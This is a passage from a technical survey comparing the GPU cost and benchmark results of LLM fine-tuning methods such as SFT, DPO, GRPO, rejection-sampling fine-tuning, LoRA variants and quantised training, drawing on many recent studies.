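SFT can require far more adapter capacity. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss at about one bit per token, and the total loss over the first pass is an upper limit on what the model would have to store to memorise the data. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 10 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter can hold. The 46,000 long solutions that Limozin and colleagues used for SFT come to about 190 million bits. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B is too small for that, with room for about 80 million bits, but a rank-64 adapter can hold about 320 million. A model can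 learn to solve problems without memorising every solution, so the rank it needs may be much lower.

The experiments did not include DPO, but the same reasoning suggests that it can resemble either SFT or GRPO. If the starting model wrote both answers, the only information in a pair is which answer people preferred, which is at most one bit. If a different model wrote the preferred answers, their wording also carries information, as it does in SFT.

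### Training 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an adapter can be. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains two vectors for every weight matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of each matrix $W$, then freezes them and learns only how to recombine them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

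$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the main directions, usually two, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91 per cent on GSM8K after GRPO with 13 trained parameters, and 95 per cent with 120. After SFT with the same numbers of parameters, it scored 83 and 84 per cent. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, while the GRPO run could have provided up to 90,000 bits, one for each of four rollouts on 7,500 problems over three passes. The policy evidently needed only a tiny part of that information. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

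The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent, while its results table lists 88.2 per cent for that model and 76.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model. If 88.2 is the right baseline, 13 parameters added only about 3 points, and SFT with 13 parameters made the model worse. The comparison with SFT also changes both the training method and the source of the answers. Testing rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses the model's own correct answers, would help separate their effects.

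The results are clearer on harder problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after GRPO, with the number of trained parameters in brackets. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another study.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest adapter | A few hundred parameters | About 100,000 | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 | 48.0 |
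| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 54.4 (392) | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training just 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter instruction model two thirds of the improvement from full training, but the smaller model got less than a third from training 16. The mathematics model still scored 4.5 points lower with 100,000 trained parameters than with full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to get the same result, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

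TinyLoRA saves almost no training memory compared with rank-1 LoRA. The 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter take only 48 MB at 16 bytes each, and both methods still need memory for the activations and 16 GB of frozen weights.

### Replications and contrary results

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original, repeats the reinforcement learning result with SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps of GRPO, a rank-1 adapter earned about the same rewards on the training problems as full fine-tuning and used much less memory. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B with little data, for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

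Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for SFT and ranks from 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter has 700 million parameters and takes 11 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The adapter and frozen weights together take 27 GB before activations, which is too much for a 24 GB card that could hold a rank-1 run. A lower rank is probably enough for a small SFT dataset.

The guide also advises using batches smaller than 32. This is difficult in GRPO, where one prompt can have 32 rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab reported the problem with large batches only for SFT.

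Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA at the usual low ranks learned less programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning. They used about 100,000 examples for SFT and about 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining. LoRA's limited capacity could explain much of the gap, especially with the larger dataset.

It does not explain the results of Sun and colleagues, who ran GRPO on GSM8K with rank-32 adapters on all linear layers and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA scored 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning on all five models. Any one gap could be chance, since the test has only about 1,300 questions, but five in the same direction suggest a small real loss. They tried only one learning rate per method, so a better one might have closed the gap.

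The evidence for very low ranks comes mainly from mathematics problems and from Qwen and Llama models. Many of the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Training a model on a new language or a body of facts, rather than on tasks that use its existing abilities, may require a much larger adapter.

### Why LoRA saves memory more reliably than time

LoRA reliably saves memory, but how much time it saves depends on how efficiently the GPU runs the small extra matrix multiplications that Ko blamed for slow steps. Each adapter adds two, so putting adapters on all 196 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-7B's layers adds 392 matrix multiplications to every forward pass.

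LoRA slows the forward pass most, because it adds computation there and removes none. When Ko timed TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 1,024-token sequences, adapters lengthened the forward pass from 71 to 98 milliseconds. The backward pass went from 134 to 131 milliseconds, because skipping the gradients of the frozen weights roughly offset the extra multiplications. Larger models should benefit more, because the skipped multiplications grow faster than the added ones.

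Ko also tested partial connection adaptation (PaCA), which trains selected columns of the existing matrices and so needs no extra multiplications. Ko ran the test with Llama 2 7B on a single A6000 GPU, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Training | Time | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.9 |
| LoRA | 7 h 17 min | 52.2 |
| PaCA, all layers | 6 h 4 min | 52.0 |
| PaCA, upper three quarters of the layers | 5 h 16 min | 52.0 |
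| PaCA, upper half of the layers | 4 h 19 min | 47.1 |

Freezing the lowest quarter of the layers saved time at no visible cost, but freezing half lost most of the improvement.

In GRPO, LoRA can save even less time, because it does not speed up generation. If generation takes 90 per cent of a step, shortening the update by a third would shorten the step by only about 3 per cent. An adapter that slowed generation by 4 per cent would cancel that saving. Sun and colleagues found that steps took 1.4 to 2.4 times as long with adapters as without. They do not explain why, but the small multiplications in the update are unlikely to account for so large a delay on their own.

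### Fewer bits per weight

With LoRA, the frozen weights often take up most of the remaining memory. A lab can compress, or quantise, them to 8 or 4 bits each. According to *QeRL* (2025), 4-bit storage reduces a model to 25 to 30 per cent of its 16-bit size, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB instead of 14.

The effect on speed depends on the format. QLoRA, the older method, uses a 4-bit format called NF4 that makes generation slow. In tests on an H100, it ran reinforcement learning at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of ordinary LoRA. QeRL uses NVFP4, a format with faster supporting software, and ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as LoRA. Its generation is faster because the GPU reads only about a quarter as many bytes of weights. SFT and DPO save memory this way but don't gain this speed. The speed measurements cover only the first 30 steps, when answers were still short.

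Neurohive's *QeRL*, a news report on the method, says that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 90.8 per cent on GSM8K with QeRL, 88.1 with 16-bit LoRA and 85.0 with QLoRA. It attributes QeRL's lead to rounding errors that make the model's answers more varied during training. Rounding errors cannot be the whole explanation, because QLoRA also rounds to 4 bits and scored lowest. The LoRA score is about the same as the 88.2 per cent that Morris and colleagues list for the model without further training, so differences in prompts or scoring may matter as much as the training method.

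Storing weights in 8 bits is a more cautious choice. *EpiLoRA* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with adapters on Qwen3.5-9B, which is slightly larger than a small model, using one 48 GB L40S GPU. Storing the trainer's weights in 8 bits saved 6.5 GiB, and a 200-step run took 7.2 GPU-hours with or without this change. Clearing the KV cache between generation phases left room for a 21 GiB cache instead of a 10 GiB one, with no measurable delay for answers of up to 2,048 tokens. One configuration, in which the trainer and the engine shared a single 8-bit copy of the weights, scored 3.4 points lower than 16-bit training (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.7 points).

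Online training has an additional problem if the engine that generates answers rounds numbers more heavily than the trainer does. The two then assign different probabilities to the same tokens, so the model is trained on answers from a slightly different policy. The trainer can correct for this by reweighting tokens, or the engine can round less and run more slowly. On an H100, *EpiLoRA* needed 4.2 GPU-hours with less rounding and 3.1 with more rounding and a correction.

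### Training every weight on one gaming card

Quantisation can also make full fine-tuning possible on cheap hardware. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) describes software that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 16 GB gaming card. It does much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, recomputes activations and moves most of the training state to the computer's ordinary memory. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), 42 GB of optimiser state, 7 GB of quantised weights and 5 GB of stored activations have to move, and the total of 54 GB is near the limit of a high-end gaming PC. The software is built for training on existing text, which suits SFT. GRPO would also need an inference engine and a KV cache.

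*PocketRL* (Du, 2026), released in November, does full reinforcement learning without moving anything to ordinary memory. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, a 32 GB gaming card, in less than 8 hours for $4.71. That is less than 9 per cent of the cost of comparable models, which implies that those cost more than $52 each. PocketRL cut memory use by 84 per cent. The same cut would reduce the earlier estimate of 133 GB for full GRPO at this size to about 21 GB.

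Part of the saving comes from compressing the gradients and the optimiser state. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the product of an error signal $\delta_t$ and the layer's input $x_t$:

$$\nabla W = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^{\top}$$

Every row of the gradient is therefore a combination of the inputs. If the inputs mostly lie along a few directions, so does the gradient. PocketRL finds a small set of such directions by QR factorisation, a standard way to turn vectors into perpendicular ones, and stores the gradient and optimiser state only along them. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, keeping 128 directions would reduce the gradient from 12.8 million numbers to 0.46 million. Du found that these directions retain far more of the gradient than the random ones earlier methods used.

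The rest of the saving comes from the weights. PocketRL drops the 32-bit copy and adds half a byte to each 16-bit weight to record the rounding error, so small updates can accumulate instead of being rounded away. The weights take 2.5 bytes per parameter, or 17.5 GB. The inference engine uses the same 16-bit weights, so it needs no copy of its own.

The compression does not depend on rewards, so it could also work for SFT and DPO, although Du designed and tested it for reinforcement learning. Sharing weights with the engine helps only methods that generate answers during training.

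### Stopping the gradient halfway

Shi and colleagues' method, LoPT, saves memory by shortening the backward pass. It divides the model at its middle layer and stops the task's gradient there. The upper half learns from the usual SFT or GRPO loss. The lower half learns to produce an output from which a small temporary network can reconstruct the model's input. The trainer updates the lower half first, frees the memory, runs the lower half again and then updates the upper half, so it needs activations for only half the model at a time.

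LoPT still trains every weight, so it keeps the optimiser state, which usually takes the most memory in full fine-tuning. It also runs the lower half a second time, which adds about $NL$ operations and raises the total for an SFT example from $6NL$ to $7NL$. Shi and colleagues nonetheless report faster training, perhaps because shorter backward passes use the GPU better or need less recomputation.

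LoPT can also protect skills that SFT would damage. After full SFT on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 69.7 to 46.6 per cent. With LoPT, it rose to 72.1. Over seven tests, LoPT's average lead over full SFT was 7.2 points for this model, but only 1.3 for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With GRPO, LoPT's accuracy was close to that of ordinary training, but the saving applies only to the update, since the policy generates answers as before. The paper includes no DPO experiments.

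### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass completely. The trainer makes $N$ slightly different versions of the model by adding random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all its weights, and scores each version's answers to the same problems. It then moves the weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{R}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

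$\hat{R}_i$ measures how far version $i$ scored above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The trainer can recreate the noise from a random seed, so it stores no gradients, optimiser state or activations for a backward pass.

Sun and colleagues developed DART-ES, a variant of the evolution strategy that gives more weight to hard problems and returns more often to those that only a few versions of the model have solved. On GSM8K, it averaged 73.5 per cent over five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, against 73.3 for GRPO and 72.1 for a standard evolution strategy. It used 21 to 51 per cent less memory per GPU than GRPO, and each step took 15 to 50 per cent less time.

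The speed comparison overstates DART-ES's advantage. For Qwen2.5-3B, each DART-ES step generated 15,360 answers in 173 seconds, while each GRPO step generated 2,048 in 296 seconds. GRPO must have spent most of that time on something other than generation, probably on moving training state to and from ordinary memory, which the DART-ES runs did not do. A lab with enough GPU memory to avoid those transfers could run GRPO much faster. The comparison also covers only single steps, and the cost of a run depends on how many it takes.

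### Which savings work with which method

Evolution strategies need only a score for each answer, so they are a substitute for GRPO. Most of the other savings apply more widely.

| Saving | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Yes, with a higher rank for large datasets | Yes | Yes, often at a very low rank |
| 4-bit or 8-bit frozen weights | Less memory | Less memory | Less memory, and faster generation in some formats |
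| Compressed gradients and optimiser state | Should work | Should work | Tested |
| Gradient stopped halfway | Tested | Should work | Tested, but helps only the update |
| Clearing the KV cache between updates | No use | No use | Yes |
| Sending only the adapter to the engine | No use | No use | Yes |

Very low ranks are useful to labs that rent GPUs on separate machines. Dirhoussi (2026) notes in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* that a rank-1 adapter is only a few megabytes, so the trainer can send it to the inference engines through ordinary cloud storage instead of a fast direct connection.

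In *Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning*, Lee and Tong propose reducing the memory needed for GRPO's update by training the policy on a small selection of the tokens in each answer. This method works with LoRA. The policy still has to generate every answer in full, so the method has little effect on total time when generation takes up most of it.

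## Head-to-head trials that record both results and cost

A method that takes 15 times as much GPU time as SFT may still be worthwhile if it produces a much better model. To judge that, a lab needs trials that compare several methods on the same model and task, and record both scores and GPU-hours. Few papers report both, and their results differ on which method is best.

### A task with known correct outputs

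In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to compare two texts on the same subject, such as two news reports or two reviews of a scientific paper. Each model had to copy the pairs of clauses that agree (overlap), the pairs that contradict each other (conflict), and the clauses in each text that have no counterpart in the other (unique). Larger models wrote the reference lists for about 22,600 pairs of texts, 16,900 of them for training. Human annotators agreed with 83 to 96 per cent of the entries they checked, depending on the type of list.

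All three methods used these reference lists. For SFT, the reference list was the example answer. For DPO, it was the preferred answer, and the rejected answer was a flawed list, either generated by Llama-3.2-1B or made by adding errors to the reference list. For GRPO, the model being trained generated eight lists per prompt, and a program compared each with the reference list. Nine-tenths of the reward was the F1 score, which is high only if a list includes most of the correct clauses and few wrong ones. The rest was for using the right format.

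The table gives the cost of training a rank-16 adapter for one type of list, with three passes over the data. The predictions come from the earlier operation counts for LoRA with checkpointing and eight rollouts.

| Method | Hours | H100 GPUs | GPU-hours | Relative to SFT | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 1 | 33 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | 80 | 2 to 4 | 160–320 | 15–29 | 10.7–16 |

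The operation count predicts DPO's GPU time well. It fits only the low end of the range for GRPO, and slow generation could easily account for the rest. The hours are estimates, and Hossain and Karmaker do not break them down by model size. They trained a separate adapter for each of the four lists, so training all four for one model takes about 44 GPU-hours with SFT, 130 with DPO and 640 to 1,280 with GRPO. Testing a model on all four lists took another 36 to 44 GPU-hours, about as long as the four SFT runs.

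The most expensive method did not give the best results. These are the F1 scores for the smallest and largest models, out of 100:

| Model | Training | Overlap | Conflict | Unique to text A | Unique to text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 4.8 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| | SFT | 50.2 | 34.0 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| | DPO | 18.7 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| | GRPO | 25.4 | 5.5 | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
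| | SFT | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| | DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| | GRPO | 55.6 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 77.5 |

Hossain and Karmaker suggest that SFT did best because the other two methods give the model little guidance on which entries to correct. SFT specifies the right token at every position. GRPO gives the whole list one score, so the right entries become more or less likely along with the wrong ones. In DPO, the correct and flawed lists may differ in only a few entries, so the signal is weak. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two lists, so training can reduce it by making the flawed list less likely without making the correct one more likely. That may be why DPO lowered the larger model's score on conflicts.

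GRPO also needs the model to succeed at least partly on some attempts. On average, a pair of texts has about 2 conflicts, while each text has nearly 20 unique clauses. A weak model that copies out clauses almost at random will get some of the unique ones right but almost none of the conflicts. For Qwen3-0.6B, all eight conflict lists in most groups probably scored zero, so the policy could learn little from them. This would explain why GRPO raised the model's conflict score by only 4 points but its scores on unique clauses by more than 50.

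SFT on a quarter of the data beat GRPO on the full set. With that SFT run, Qwen3-8B scored 57.8 on overlap, 47.9 on conflict and about 78 to 80 on unique clauses. If training time fell in proportion to the data, the run took about 3 GPU-hours, against at least 160 for GRPO.

The settings may have exaggerated SFT's lead. Its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, and Hossain and Karmaker do not report trying other rates for any method. They ran SFT and DPO in TRL but GRPO in EasyR1, which is based on verl, so part of the difference in time may come from the software. Labs often run SFT before DPO or GRPO, but here both started from a general instruction-following model, so the trial does not show whether a short GRPO run after SFT would have improved the scores further.

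### When DPO is almost the same as SFT

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) found almost no difference between SFT and DPO on a simpler task. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. DPO used the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.87 per cent with SFT alone, 89.46 with DPO alone and 90.05 with SFT followed by DPO.

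Feng and Yang attribute the similar results to the similarity of the training signals, and the formulas bear this out. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(m)$, and the DPO loss in the paper has no reference model, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

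With $\beta$ at 0.2, the only difference is that DPO multiplies $m$ by 0.2. DPO also avoids its usual extra computation, because one forward pass gives the probabilities of both labels. One pass over the 283,000 training examples took about 7 minutes on an H100. SFT reached its best score after nine passes, or about 65 minutes. The extra 0.18 points from DPO took five more passes. Feng and Yang ran each setting only once and do not treat gaps this small as significant.

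The other task was continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, with only 131 poems for training. For DPO, the preferred answer was Shakespeare's own text and the rejected one was the model's attempt. DPO improved a text-similarity score by at most 0.28 points over SFT, about as much as the score typically varied when the same model wrote the lines again.

Two other choices affected accuracy on the Quora task more than adding DPO did. SFT on all the weights scored about 2 points higher than SFT with an adapter, and the adapter saved no noticeable time. A higher learning rate for the adapters might have narrowed the gap, since theirs was only four times the rate for full fine-tuning and Thinking Machines Lab found ten times to be best. Data variety mattered even more. In about 14 minutes of training, two passes over all the examples gave 86.8 per cent accuracy, while ten passes over a tenth of them gave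 83.3 per cent.

### Paying for explanations

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained models to predict how people choose between two options, such as a guaranteed $27 or a gamble that pays $25 nine times out of ten and $92 otherwise. They had people's actual choices for about 14,600 such problems and trained on 13,100 of them. With SFT, the model learned to state what percentage of people chose each option. With GRPO, it wrote out its reasoning before predicting, and its reward was higher the closer the prediction was to the true percentage. Both methods trained rank-32 adapters.

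| Model | Method | GPU-hours | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 5 (A100) | 0.0144 |
| | GRPO | 320 (H100) | 0.0148 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | SFT | 3 (A100) | 0.0162 |
| | GRPO | 160 (H100) | 0.0526 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO took 64 times as many GPU-hours as SFT, even though it ran on a faster type of GPU, and its predictions were no more accurate. The ratio is so high because GRPO's answers were much longer. An SFT answer has fewer than 30 tokens, while GRPO generated 12 rollouts per problem, mostly of 500 to 650 tokens each, or roughly 6,000 to 7,800 in total. Because the GRPO-trained model writes out its reasoning, it also takes more compute to use. Running every saved version of the model on the full dataset took about 30 A100-hours for GRPO and 5 for SFT.

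GRPO was worth considering only because Zhu and colleagues wanted explanations as well as predictions. When they gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model reasoning written by the GRPO version, its error fell from 0.069 to 0.021. Reasoning written by the SFT version did not help (the error was 0.079). In a small test, 20 people preferred the GRPO version's reasoning to the untrained model's in 61.5 per cent of comparisons. The 2-billion-parameter model did not learn to calculate and compare the average payoffs of the two options, which probably explains its poor predictions after GRPO.

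Pilot and control runs took about another 2,500 H100-hours, nearly eight times as many as the main run. Standard GRPO had made the model predict 50 per cent for every problem, and several changes to the reward did not help. No longer dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards solved the problem. If all 12 predictions are nearly the same, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages.

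### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

A lab often knows the final answer to each problem but has no example of the reasoning that leads to it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) gets these examples from the model's own responses, keeping those that reach the correct answer. In the pen example, RFT would train on the one rollout that reached 69 and ignore the other three, whereas GRPO would make those three less likely.

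Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared the two methods using rank-64 adapters on Qwen3-4B-Base, which has only been pretrained. The task was to solve computer-generated counting problems. In one problem, the steps are to take the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652. A program can check it exactly, but there is no worked solution to copy.

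Both methods used three sets of training problems. The easy set had 100 problems that the untrained model solved in at least 6 of 8 attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems, split almost equally between easy, medium and hard. The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the untrained model solved at least once but not every time. Problems like these produce GRPO groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

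RFT generated 192 answers per problem before training began, or 19,200 for each set of 100 problems. GRPO also generated 19,200 for each set, but it sampled them from the current policy during training, over 300 steps of 8 problems with 8 rollouts each. On the curated set, RFT had only 14,016 answers. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for RFT on each set and kept the best. GRPO used a single recipe, mostly from Bauer and colleagues, who had trained models on the same task. GRPO's learning rate was ten times the one used for GRPO in Hossain and Karmaker's trial.

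Chaudhry ran each combination of method and problem set three times, with different random seeds. The accuracies below are averages on 300 new problems, and the H100-hours are totals for all three runs.

| Problems | Method | Accuracy (%) | Training | Trying other settings | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 67.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Easy | RFT | 65.9 | 21.3 | 30.1 | 1.8 | 53.1 |
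| | GRPO | 74.3 | 15.5 | – | 3.0 | 18.5 |
| Mixed | RFT | 69.6 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 31.0 |
| | GRPO | 78.8 | 27.1 | – | 5.0 | 32.0 |
| Curated | RFT | 66.9 | 5.9 | 18.5 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| | Iterated RFT | 70.1 | 8.0 | – | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| | GRPO | 77.8 | 25.1 | – | 4.4 | 29.4 |

GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. Chaudhry planned only the curated-set comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the results. Those two are fairer, though, because both methods generated the same number of answers in them.

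A length limit complicates the comparison, because any answer that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong and GRPO had taught the model to write longer answers. Even if every RFT answer cut off at the limit had been right and every such GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 per cent of the GRPO models' answers, which is too many to support a firm conclusion.

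### What GRPO learned that RFT did not

Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29 per cent of them, the RFT models 23 to 30 per cent and the GRPO models 41 to 58 per cent. RFT had few hard examples to learn from, because a problem the model rarely solves yields few correct answers. On the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers that RFT kept were for hard problems, although such problems made up a third of the set. Chaudhry did not test the obvious remedy of limiting the number of answers kept for each problem.

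Restricting RFT to the curated problems did not help, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of the gap. The same restriction made almost no difference to GRPO, because groups without contrast already contribute nothing to its updates. On the mixed set, those groups rose from just over a quarter of all groups in the first 25 steps to about two thirds in the last 25, so most of the answers generated by the end of the run did not help train the policy.

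RFT's training data also goes out of date as the policy improves. Iterated RFT addresses this by repeating the whole procedure. Chaudhry ran three rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30 per cent. The gain is uncertain because testing the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Iterated RFT also trained on more answers than the single-round version, so fresher data may not explain all of the gain.

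The other 70 per cent of the gap could come from several differences, including more frequent sampling, a higher learning rate and learning from wrong answers. Chaudhry cites two earlier studies in which methods that train on filtered answers came close to GRPO. The methods in both studies kept sampling from the current policy throughout training.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, provide some evidence that wrong answers matter too. They tested RAFT, a form of RFT that samples eight new answers per problem throughout training and trains on the best one. They also tested a version of GRPO that ignores answers with below-average rewards. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on 1,800 of its problems.

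| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 37.9 | 61.1 |
| SFT | 39.5 | 33.8 | 63.8 |
| RAFT | 14.1 | 41.8 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, better answers only | 35.6 | 41.3 | 70.6 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 43.0 | 71.0 |

The smallest model soon produced only very short, useless answers when it had no wrong answers to learn from. For the two larger models, the gaps were only 0.4 to 4 points, so learning from wrong answers may matter much less once a model is reasonably capable. Carrino and colleagues do not report GPU-hours, but by the operation count, RAFT takes about a quarter as much computation per prompt as GRPO ($22NL$ against $80NL$) because it trains on one answer in eight. It saves no generation time, since it generates as many answers as GRPO.

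GRPO made Chaudhry's model more reliable but did not help it solve more problems. With random sampling, the average success rate of a single attempt rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70 and 77 per cent. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98 per cent at least once, and the GRPO models 96 to 97 per cent. If answers can be checked while the model is in use, as with code that has unit tests, a lab could therefore generate several answers from the untrained model instead of training it. With eight attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 80 per cent at least once, but this takes about eight times as much generation as a single attempt.

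Chaudhry also ran GRPO with two rewards that ignored whether the answer was right. Random rewards lowered accuracy from 67.3 to 47.7 per cent. Rewarding any complete answer in the right format lowered it to 63.7 per cent, whereas rewarding correct answers with the same seed raised it to 78.7. These tests used the model's most likely answer. With random sampling, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5 to 60.3 per cent, more than any form of RFT achieved. Some apparent gains in reasoning may therefore come from learning to finish an answer and state it clearly.

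### GPU-hours with tuning included

GRPO used 18.5 GPU-hours on the easy set, against 53.1 for RFT. On the other two sets it used 3 to 12 per cent more than RFT. RFT's totals would be higher if they included generating its answers, which Chaudhry counted separately because all the RFT runs used the same answers.

Even excluding tuning, GRPO took less time on the easy set, because the best RFT setting made eight passes over 13,834 correct answers. That came to 47 million training tokens per run, compared with 12 million for GRPO. On the mixed and curated sets, RFT trained on fewer tokens than GRPO, and a single RFT run took about a quarter as long as a GRPO run.

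These runs are another test of the operation count. The predictions use the earlier LoRA figures of $4N$ operations per trained token and $2N$ per generated token.

| Problems | Tokens trained on, RFT | Tokens trained on, GRPO | GRPO / RFT, predicted | GRPO / RFT, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.2 million | 12.4 million | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Mixed | 15.9 million | 23.0 million | 2.2 | 3.9 |
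| Curated | 13.4 million | 20.6 million | 2.3 | 4.3 |

In all three cases, GRPO's running time relative to RFT's was about 1.8 times the predicted ratio. A lab with a similar set-up could multiply the operation count by about two to estimate how long a GRPO run will take, but the factor could be much larger with other software or small batches.

The totals probably understate the cost of GRPO on a new task, because a lab would have to find its own settings. GRPO needed no tuning here because Bauer and colleagues had already published settings for this task. One GRPO run on the mixed set took about 9 GPU-hours, so trying eight other settings, as Chaudhry did for RFT, would have added about 72 GPU-hours. GRPO would then have cost more than three times as much as RFT.

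DPO can also take a lot of compute to tune. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a systematic study of DPO's settings, reports the H100-hours for many runs on two preference datasets. Its experiments on Qwen3-8B took 169 hours of training and 86 of testing with one dataset, and 1,578 and 500 with the other. For Qwen3-0.6B, testing took longer than training with both datasets. A lab that wants one good model would need far fewer runs, but testing would still take a substantial share of the GPU time.

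### Why the winner changes

SFT won at clause extraction and GRPO won at counting mainly because the available data suited different methods. A reference list of clauses contains every token the model should write. SFT trains on all of it, while GRPO reduces it to a single score. In the counting task, the known answer is just a number and doesn't include the reasoning that leads to it, which is the difficult part. RFT can only reinforce reasoning the model already produces, mostly on problems it already finds easy. GRPO can learn from every attempt the checker scores, including the wrong ones.

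SFT can still work on answers without reasoning if the model can learn to give the answer directly. Zhu and colleagues' model learned to predict people's choices without writing reasoning. Chaudhry did not test SFT on the final numbers alone, but a model of this size is unlikely to square several numbers, reverse their digits and find the median without writing down the steps.

School mathematics problems often come with both worked solutions and checkable answers, so a lab can use either method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares SFT and DPO with SGRPO, an online variant of GRPO, on GSM8K:

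| Model size | Method | GPU-hours | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | SFT or DPO | 0.07 | 14.4 |
| | SGRPO | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 0.23 | 23.2 |
| | DPO | 0.33 | 17.9 |
| | SGRPO | 2.8 | 26.8 |
| 7B | SFT | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 8.0 |

For the smallest model, SGRPO took almost 90 times as many GPU-hours as SFT and gained slightly less. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO gained 3.6 points more than SFT and took 12 times as many GPU-hours, but almost any lab can afford the 2.8 GPU-hours it used.

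How much worked solutions help also depends on what the model can already do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in this comparison started at about 31 per cent, and SFT improved it greatly. In Carrino and colleagues' trial, a model of the same size started at 61 per cent and gained less than 3 points from SFT, but 10 from GRPO.

GSM8K scores can also exaggerate how much mathematics a model has learned. When Chaudhry tested the counting models on 500 GSM8K problems, GRPO had raised accuracy from 88.0 to about 93 per cent, but rewarding format alone had done the same.

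## Trials on preferences, where no program can check the answer

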